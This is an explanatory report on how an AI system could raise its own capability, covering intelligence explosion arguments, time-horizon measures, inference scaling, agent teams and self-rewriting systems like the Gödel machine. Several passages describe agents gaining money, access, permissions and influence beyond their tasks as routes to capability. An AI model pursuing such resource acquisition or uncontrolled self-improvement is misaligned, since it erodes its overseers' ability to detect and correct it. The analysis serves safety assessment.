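# How an AI Could Greatly Increase Its Own Capability: The Routes, Their Plausibility and What They Mean for Alignment

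## What a gain in capability is, and the routes to one

The capability of an AI system is what it can accomplish, as distinct from what it aims at. For decades capability grew because people built faster chips, gathered more data and found better methods. An AI system might also increase its own capability. It could use more computing power, rewrite its own software, do the research that leads to its successor, earn money for more chips, or gain influence over people and institutions. Some writers expect these gains to reinforce one another and compress years of AI progress into months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. Others expect each gain to reach its limits well before that. The dispute matters for alignment, the match between what an AI system aims at and what its developers or users intend, because a system that improves quickly leaves people less time to find and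 correct a mismatch.

### Models, agents and compute

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. The model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples or practice tasks. Afterwards the weights normally stay fixed, and the developer can copy them like any other file.

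A model on its own only responds to its input. A scaffold is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and returns the result of each step to it. Together they make an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. A developer can therefore make an agent more capable by improving its scaffold, without changing the model's weights.

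Compute means computing work. Training compute is used to set a model's weights, inference compute to run the finished model, and experimental compute to test research ideas. The same chips can often do all three, so a company can speed up its research without buying anything by moving chips from serving customers to running experiments. Better methods can also reduce the amount of compute needed. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

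An agent's cognitive capability, or what it can work out, is different from its strategic options, which are the courses of action open to it in the world given its abilities, access and resources. If a manager gives a firm's invoice-processing agent authority to make large payments and access to the staff's email, the agent would do no better on any test, but it could now hire contractors, rent computers and write to people in the firm's name. If the firm instead installs a far stronger model on an isolated machine with no payment authority, the agent gains a great deal of cognitive capability but very few options. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) lists money, energy, allies and power over others among the resources that help an AI reach its goals without making it more intelligent, and a single password can have the same effect.

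Extra intelligence may also bring less influence than expected, because some events are hard to predict however clever the forecaster is. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that people are close to them. In a large forecasting contest, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other entrants predicted events 100 days ahead.

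### I. J. Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
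2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good inferred that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Many later retellings omit that condition, though Gizmodo includes it.

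Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but step 4 does not follow from step 3. The word "unquestionably" stands in for the missing argument. Six years earlier, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) had made the same unsupported inference, stating that an explosion would "clearly" occur once a machine could design a better machine.

The gap concerns every later machine in the series. Suppose that people build a machine somewhat better than themselves at designing machines, and that it designs a successor beyond anything people could have built. For the series to continue, the successor must be enough of an improvement as a designer to produce another step of similar size, and so must every machine after it. This assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which the philosopher David Chalmers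 named the proportionality thesis. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. A 10% improvement might lead to one of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Good's premises are compatible with this outcome and also with one in which every generation improves on the last by 10%, so that fifty generations multiply the starting level by more than a hundred.

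A smaller gap in Good's definition is that it compares the machine with any one person, whereas large numbers of people design modern AI systems, building on one another's work. Turchin observes that humanity's collective intelligence is far above any individual's. A machine that outdid any engineer working alone might still achieve less than the whole field, unless it ran very fast or in many copies.

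Abilities also do not all have to rise together. Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence", using one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about for its own sake. The second grows only as far as it depends on the first. Whether getting better at programming also makes a system better at, say, choosing a research direction is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence as of 2026 is mixed.

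### One-off gains and feedback loops

A gain in capability can be a one-off, or it can be part of a feedback loop in which each gain helps to produce the next. A system can improve itself without starting a loop, as when a compiler, the program that turns written code into machine instructions, compiles its own code and becomes faster. Turchin cites a gain of around 20%, after which the improvement levels off. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then contribute more. No system has to edit itself for this to happen. For example, a model that helps engineers train its successor is already part of such a loop.

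One-off gains can still be very large. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, surpassed the best human players after several hours of training against itself, without redesigning how it learned. Turchin argues that an AI could reach a mild form of superintelligence without recursion, because small gains in about thirty parts of a system might multiply. Thirty gains of 10% each would combine to a factor of about seventeen if they were independent, but in practice a faster chip and a more efficient program may relieve the same bottleneck.

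Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, questions Good's "unquestionably" and treats the matter as one of returns on reinvestment. He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. In the first reactor, at Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. Had *k* been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled in a tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, but the example separates two quantities that people often confuse, the strength of a feedback loop and the time each cycle takes. For AI, the cycle time is the generation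 time, which is how long a system needs to produce an improved successor and put it to work.

It is unclear which past gains in capability could be repeated. Language and writing, which let knowledge accumulate across millions of people, may explain much of why humans reached the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but a species can acquire them only once. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that it would be odd if no large gains of this kind remained, since people still cannot copy skills directly into one another or extend their brains onto new hardware.

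### The routes to a gain

Writers classify the possible sources of a gain differently. Yudkowsky names more computing power, faster computers and better algorithms. Chalmers distinguishes growth in speed from growth in intelligence, and credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with another idea, a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. Turchin's list is the longest, with four levels inside the system (hardware, learning, code and goals) and two outside it (resources other than AI, and the number of AIs). For some levels, Turchin guesses the size of the gain, with two to five times at most from faster serial processing in the early stages, and perhaps 100 to 1,000 times from spreading onto more machines or from specialised chips. These guesses date from 2018 and aren't based on measurements. They are also estimates of processing power, which is not the same as capability.

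The six levels need some regrouping to be useful to an assessor. A change of goals alters what a system aims at but not necessarily what it can accomplish, so it belongs under alignment. Learning and code belong together because in a neural network both result in changed weights. Hardware should be split in two, because running an existing model for longer on chips its owner already has can start immediately, while getting more chips takes money, suppliers and factories. Automated research should be a separate category because it is the clearest candidate for a feedback loop.

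| Route | What increases | Overlap with the six levels | One-off gain or loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing for the same model | Time spent on each problem, number of copies | Hardware, number of AIs | One-off |
| Rewriting its own code or weights | Quality of the scaffold or the model | Learning, code | A loop only if the new version is also better at rewriting |
| Automating AI research | Algorithmic efficiency, quality of successor models | Learning, code, number of AIs | A loop, whose strength is in dispute |
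| More chips and money | Training, inference and experimental compute | Hardware, resources other than AI | A slow loop, through sales and factories |
| Influence in the world | Strategic options | Resources other than AI | Mostly one-off, but it can feed the other routes |

### Measuring capability: the time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, devised the best-known measure. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic test of success. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. The researchers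 then ran each agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* the human time for the task, *h* the agent's horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The function σ turns any number into a probability and zero into one half, so an agent has an even chance on a task exactly as long as its horizon. Kwa and colleagues also found that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. An agent with that β and a two-hour horizon would complete roughly 35% of four-hour tasks and 12% of twenty-hour tasks.

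Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

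Progress reports usually give a doubling time, which converts into yearly growth by the formula 2^(365/*d*), with *d* in days. If the horizon doubles every 105 days, it doubles about 3.48 times in a year and grows by a factor of about 11, so a one-hour horizon becomes an eleven-hour horizon. Small errors in *d* change the result considerably, since a doubling time 10% shorter gives a factor of more than 14, and one 10% longer gives about 9. The choice of period matters even more. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised the number of tasks to 228, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period from 2019 (a yearly factor of about 3.6), 131 days from 2023 (about 7) and 89 days from 2024 (about 17).

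The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum author ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the human times, which METR treats as exact, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 set, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the others. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

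A tenfold rise is also harder to achieve at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared the result with its human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Human time is an imperfect guide to difficulty in any case. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions that simple spatial reasoning is quick for people but hard for AI, while other tasks that would take a person extremely long are quick for AI.

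### The Epoch Capabilities Index and what both measures miss

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard test sets, into a single capability score. It draws on item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together. In the simplest version, the natural logarithm of the odds of success equals ability minus difficulty. A model that scores 50% on one benchmark and 10% on another has odds of 1 to 1 on the first and 1 to 9 on the second, so the second is about 2.2 units more difficult. With enough models taking overlapping sets of benchmarks, even two models that never took the same test can receive comparable scores. But the index is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Anyone can understand a measure such as two hours of skilled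 work, while a point on the ECI has meaning only within the scale, and whether equal intervals on that scale are equal gains depends on the modelling assumptions.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that progress on both measures became roughly twice as fast in 2024. The agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely heavily on the kind of task that a computer can mark and that developers train their models to do well.

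In much valuable work, by contrast, the goal may be vague, other people may be involved, and nobody may know for months whether the result was any good. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 signs of such "messiness" and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although performance on both improved at a similar rate. Knowing the context also matters. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. A one-day horizon is thus closer to a day's work by a newcomer than by an experienced employee.

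*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer. They did less well on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where success is quick and easy to check. Designing evaluations is a small part of AI research, so this weakness affects the route that matters most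 for a feedback loop. Neither measure captures strategic options. For example, an agent's score doesn't change when it gains a bank account.

### What to ask of any route

An assessor first needs to know how large a gain a route could yield before returns run out, and in what units that gain is measured. Computing power is an input, and a thousand times more of it may produce a much smaller gain in capability. The speed of a route depends on its generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. A change to a scaffold can take effect within minutes, a large training run takes weeks or months, and a chip factory takes years to build. Routes also have different limits. Rewriting code may stall because there is no reliable way to test whether the new version is better, research may stall because there is too little compute for experiments, and seeking influence may stall because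 people refuse to grant access.

The last thing to settle, preferably in advance, is what would show that the gain is happening. For automated research, the sign would be accelerating growth in algorithmic efficiency while the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stay level. Benchmarks won't detect a gain in influence, so someone has to track which accounts, permissions and machines each agent controls.

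## More computing for the same model: longer thinking, tools and many copies

A developer can make an AI system more capable by using more inference compute, without changing the model's weights. The model can reason for longer before it answers, work with better tools, or run in many copies at once.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which also help to classify smaller gains in capability. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. More inference compute directly increases speed and the number of copies that can run. It is less clear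 how much it improves quality, which largely determines how useful a million copies would be.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes computing to generate. A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering therefore uses more computing on the question, and later steps can build on or correct earlier ones. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures this effort by the number of tokens generated or reasoning paths explored. Developers now offer reasoning effort as a setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, has five reasoning levels, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. High settings can be expensive. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, the newer Opus 5.5 at maximum effort generated 260 million tokens on a set of ten benchmarks,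 compared with a median of 88 million for comparable models, and cost about $6 a task.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how models' results change over an unusually wide range of token budgets. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The models could submit up to 999 answers. The table compares their average results at each benchmark's usual budget and at the larger one. Because the budgets grew by very different factors, the last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

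| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
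| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench comes from a small increase in the token budget, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The mathematics figure is rough because it is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. But continued improvement can require rapidly increasing amounts of computing. If every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points, and one gain takes 9 million extra tokens, the next gain of the same size takes 90 million.

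Repeated attempts helped on every benchmark, adding between 6 and 17 points over the first submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when feedback showed whether each answer was right, and 9 when it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The gains often came early, and on FrontierMath and HealthBench three submissions achieved 90% of the gain.

These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, even one the model later abandoned. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Checking one's own work is a separate skill from producing it, and a model that lacks this skill will waste part of any larger computing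 budget. In a small pilot, using a second model to choose the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Longer runs can also lower accuracy. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) forced five models to keep working until they had used a set budget. Accuracy usually rose, then levelled off or fell, and for some agents it fell from the start. Whether a long run is worthwhile depends on the task. *Infrathon* (2026) tested agents on speeding up the software that AI models run on, comparing one long run with the best of two or four shorter ones that used the same total computing. The long run won nine of twelve comparisons, including all four on whole systems, but the best of four short runs did slightly better on the smallest components. Long runs probably do better on large systems because the agent has time to learn how the parts fit together.

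Research on human expertise suggests one reason for the plateaus. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reports that careful deliberation is typical of novices. A novice reasons step by step but often does badly because they don't know which facts matter, whereas an expert recognises the situation and usually knows at once what to do. A model without the relevant knowledge may likewise spend its extra tokens on the wrong things. The results on FrontierMath fit this account, since the two oldest models levelled off early and the later ones generally kept improving. Better training thus made extra inference compute more useful.

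### Tools, memory and scaffolds

Tools give a model exact calculation, feedback, and information that its weights don't contain. An agent that can run code can test a program instead of guessing whether it works. An agent that writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, finds out immediately which step fails. Feedback made a 16-point difference on Humanity's Last Exam, which indicates how much it can matter, but that feedback came from an answer key, which nobody has for an unsolved problem.

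Memory lets an agent with fixed weights learn from experience. The scaffold saves notes from earlier tasks and supplies them when they are relevant. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave this kind of memory to teams of one, three, five and seven agents working through a series of research tasks. Every team improved over the series, and with one model a team of three outperformed a team of five. Improving memory can therefore be cheaper than adding agents.

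A scaffold that helps one model can hinder another. The company General Reasoning built one that works like a small firm, in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work this way. With that model, the scaffold beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points. The same scaffold lowered the scores of two models without that training, each on 12 of 16 benchmarks. An assessor therefore can't assume that a scaffold's published gain will carry over to a different model. Engineers designed these scaffolds by hand, but agents can also rewrite their own, which could create a feedback loop.

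### Many copies at once

A developer can run as many copies of a model as the available chips allow, and running several at once is already routine. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 users at the company's 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day across parallel agents.

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best result. If each copy has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1%, at least one of a hundred copies will succeed 63% of the time. This works only if *p* is above zero and there is a way to recognise the right answer.

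Where results have a score, the gain from extra copies shrinks quickly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, model the expected best score as

best of *N* ≈ *m* + *s*√(2 ln *N*)

where *m* is the average score of one copy, *s* the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores, and *N* is large. With normally distributed scores, the best of 10 copies is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Wang and colleagues then ran about a hundred copies of a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, which ranged from programming graphics chips to writing formal proofs. Fifty copies achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain that a hundred did.

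Copies did better when they could share what they found. On one task, a team of ten with a common forum scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten isolated agents scored 69.1. But a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where both were tried. Large teams tend to settle on one approach, and a single team produces only one result to choose from. Ten separate teams of ten outperformed one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Averaged over the 12 tasks, they also beat 100 isolated agents by 27%. Their advantage over isolated agents was greatest where success was rare. On a task that involved formalising mathematics, the best of the ten teams scored 54.8 out of 100, and the best of 100 isolated agents scored 19.0.

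Studies disagree on how large a team of agents can grow before it stops improving. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as agents were added, while token use grew with the square of the number of agents. In logical reasoning, the accuracy of one older model, Llama-3.1-70B, dropped by 27% from one agent to eight, because redundant and inconsistent arguments disrupted the chain of reasoning. By contrast, Zarov and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept improving on 24-hour tasks from one agent to a hundred, though with diminishing returns. This difference can't be attributed to the stronger model alone, because the tasks and scaffolds also differed.

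Copies also share the same weights, so they are prone to the same mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small pilot how many of a team's members contribute independent evidence. The key quantity is an exponent. Extra agents still add something if it is positive, but they cannot raise the team above a hard ceiling if it is near zero.

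Adding agents can also speed up a job only so much. Under Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, *N* workers finish a job faster by a factor of at most 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*), where *f* is the share of the work that can be done in parallel. If *f* is 0.9, ten agents are at most 5.3 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than ten times as fast. If *f* is 0.5, no number can be more than twice as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams on tasks of known structure and found that extra agents generally helped more on tasks with more parallel work, as the law predicts, although results depended on the model.

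A team's gain can come from using more tokens as well as from working in parallel. When Zarov and colleagues let a single agent think for as many tokens as the whole firm used, it recovered about four fifths of the firm's advantage. The firm reached similar scores in about a third of the time, so most of its benefit was speed in Bostrom's sense. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a single agent gained less from extra time. Extending its session from 6 hours to 12 raised the average score on one task only from 52.0 to 52.7, while adding a second agent for the same 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points.

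### Trading training compute for inference compute

If a model improves when it thinks for longer, a developer can reach a given level of performance either with a larger training run or with more inference on a smaller model. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI described this trade-off in 2023, before developers offered customers a setting for how long a model reasons. They found that extra inference could replace some training compute, but only over a limited range.

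Whether to spend more on training or on inference depends on how often the model will face the task, because a developer pays for training once and for inference every time. If an extra $100 million of training would save $1 of inference per task, it would pay for itself after 100 million tasks, so it makes sense for everyday questions. For a single valuable problem, such as a proof or a chip design, heavy inference is far cheaper. It can also give the model's owner an early look at what the next generation of models will do routinely.

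Wang and colleagues recently compared their teams of ten small models with GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, at equal dollar cost. One team cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. On four of eight tasks, the teams beat five GPT-5.6-sol agents for the same money. In formalising mathematics, for example, one GPT-5.6-sol agent did better than one team, but eight teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for five GPT-5.6-sol agents. GPT-5.6-sol's results varied little from run to run, so buying more runs added little.

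The pricing in this comparison favours the small model, because Wang and colleagues used the cost of the chips for it but OpenAI's charge per token for GPT-5.6-sol, which presumably includes a profit. The comparison also covers only tasks with an automatic scorer. On tasks where good results are hard to tell from bad ones, a developer can't easily pick out the best of many attempts by a weaker model.

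### How many researchers one developer could run

Copies matter most for the prospects of an intelligence explosion if they can do AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level. Such companies now employ thousands. The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, and divides the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens that a day of research takes:

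- **Supply:** OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day.
- **Tokens per researcher-day:** in a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours.
- **Central estimate:** 10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researchers.
- **Range:** allowing a tenfold error either way in the tokens per researcher-day gives 2 million to 200 million.

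So "at least millions" is the bottom of the range. The figure combines the number of copies with how fast each one works. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a rate of 52.8 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5. At that rate, one copy would produce a researcher-day's 500,000 tokens in about 2.6 hours, if it never had to wait for a program to run. About 2.2 million copies, each doing nine researcher-days of work every 24 hours, would then do the work of twenty million researchers.

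The number of tokens per researcher-day is the weakest input. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that an AI worker generates 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, or 2.9 million per eight-hour day. That is nearly six times the figure used by Chan and colleagues, and would reduce their central estimate to about 3.5 million. The same site estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, partly because one of its methods starts from what customers pay for AI. Research may also use more tokens per day than either figure, because a researcher on a long project has to keep months of earlier results in mind, while an eight-hour benchmark task comes with a clear description and a score.

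The estimate also assumes that the developer gives all of its inference compute to research, leaving none for customers, and that an expert-level model needs no more compute to run than the models of 2026. If it needed ten times as much, the developer could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. No expert-level model existed as of September 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. The estimate of millions is therefore a projection for the day a developer has such a model.

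### The penalty for duplicated work

A thousand times as many researchers would make less than a thousand times as much progress, because many would try the same ideas. Economists represent this by assuming that *N* times as many researchers have *N*^λ times the effect. The exponent λ also appears in models of AI research as a whole. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers have about 1.5 times the effect, and a thousand times as many have 1000^0.6, or about 63 times, the effect. That is still a large increase, but less than a tenth of what a proportional increase would give.

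The result is very sensitive to λ. A thousandfold increase multiplies the effect by 16 if λ is 0.4 and by 251 if λ is 0.8. Nobody has measured λ for copies of an AI model. It could be lower than for people, because copies with the same weights are likely to have similar ideas, or higher, because copies can read one another's notes in seconds and a developer can assign each group a different approach. Historical estimates for human AI researchers are little help. Chan and colleagues average three of them to get 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their effect. It is hard to believe that adding researchers would do this on its own, and the estimate may partly reflect the rapid growth in compute over the same years.

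The penalty applies to the number of researchers, not their speed, because working faster does not duplicate anyone's work. Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed. If λ is 0.6, making every researcher 2.5 times as fast has the same effect as having 4.6 times as many, provided their experiments speed up as well. A developer with a fixed stock of chips may therefore do better with fewer, faster copies.

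### Whether enough novices can equal one expert

These calculations treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to copies of a mediocre AI. Chan and colleagues partly agree, accepting that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

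Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks, of which AI can perform a share α and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited copies, total research effort can then exceed what people would achieve alone by a factor of at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90% of them. If tasks cannot make up for one another at all, σ is zero and the ceilings are 2 and 10. They exceed 1 because people are free to concentrate on the tasks that remain. With half the tasks still in human hands, and λ at 0.6, millions of copies would speed up progress about threefold at most, where the simpler calculation gave 63 times for a thousandfold increase.

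This model does not fully remove the Radford problem. Within a single task, Tadepalli still treats many attempts that each use little computing as equivalent to one excellent attempt. That assumption is reasonable for fixing a bug, but it is in dispute for choosing a research direction, which may have been a large part of Radford's contribution.

Experiments with large teams in 2026 show that using more agents can make up for using weaker ones in some kinds of work. The small models that overtook GPT-5.6-sol are one example. A much larger one is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, had been an open question for about 90 years and was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how roughly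 10,000 agents working at once proved that smooth flows can break down this way, 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion output tokens. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which makes the share for Navier–Stokes about $6.5 million.

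Using many agents did replace expert judgment in one respect. A mathematician has to choose whether to look for a proof that flows stay smooth or for a counterexample, and the choice can affect their career. One expert told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed a counterexample existed. OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to each possibility, so it did not have to choose.

Nobody tried the Navier–Stokes problem with a single agent, however, as Zarov and colleagues point out, so the result cannot show how much using 10,000 agents contributed. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the company replaced it with a further trained version during the effort. The researchers also made some of the decisions that most required judgment. When a team of nearly 100 agents unexpectedly solved a related problem about fluids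 without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. They then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect each group's best insights and pass them to the others. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, one of the researchers compared this role to a bumblebee carrying information between groups.

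The run also used little compute compared with the researcher estimate. Its 130 billion tokens over 88 hours come to about 35 billion a day. That is less than half a percent of the 10^13 a day that Chan and colleagues attribute to OpenAI, though tokens from the stronger model may have taken more compute to generate. If all 10,000 agents worked throughout, each produced about 1.2 million tokens per eight hours, more than twice the estimate's allowance for a researcher-day.

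Mathematics suits large numbers of agents because checking a proof takes little effort. GPT-6 Astra translated this proof into Lean and verified it in another 17 hours, and a wrong idea from one of the 10,000 agents wasted only the tokens used to produce it. Much of AI research lacks such a check. Coding and optimisation have quick tests, but a person has to judge each design for a new evaluation, as METR's staff did, and generating more designs only gives that person more to read. Testing whether a new training method is better usually requires training a model. Radford's advantage over a crowd of students would be knowing which few ideas are worth testing that way, and none of the team experiments of 2026 measured whether a crowd of agents can make up for lacking that knowledge.

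## Systems that rewrite their own code or weights

An agent that can write software can also edit the software that runs it. If the edits make it a better programmer, its next edits may be better too, and Good's argument depends on this kind of repeated improvement. Researchers have built several such systems since 2023. Most edit only their scaffold, not the model's weights. The main difficulty is telling whether an edit is an improvement.

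### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* proposed a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The machines are named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) summarizes the design. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its environment, along with a utility function such as total expected future reward. A part of the program called the proof searcher works through pairs of proofs and new programs until it finds a proof that switching to the new program would increase utility, and the machine then switches. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

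The proof also has to show that switching now is better than searching for an even better rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore describes each rewrite as globally optimal, meaning the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that rules out a larger one. The guarantee depends on the axioms being true.

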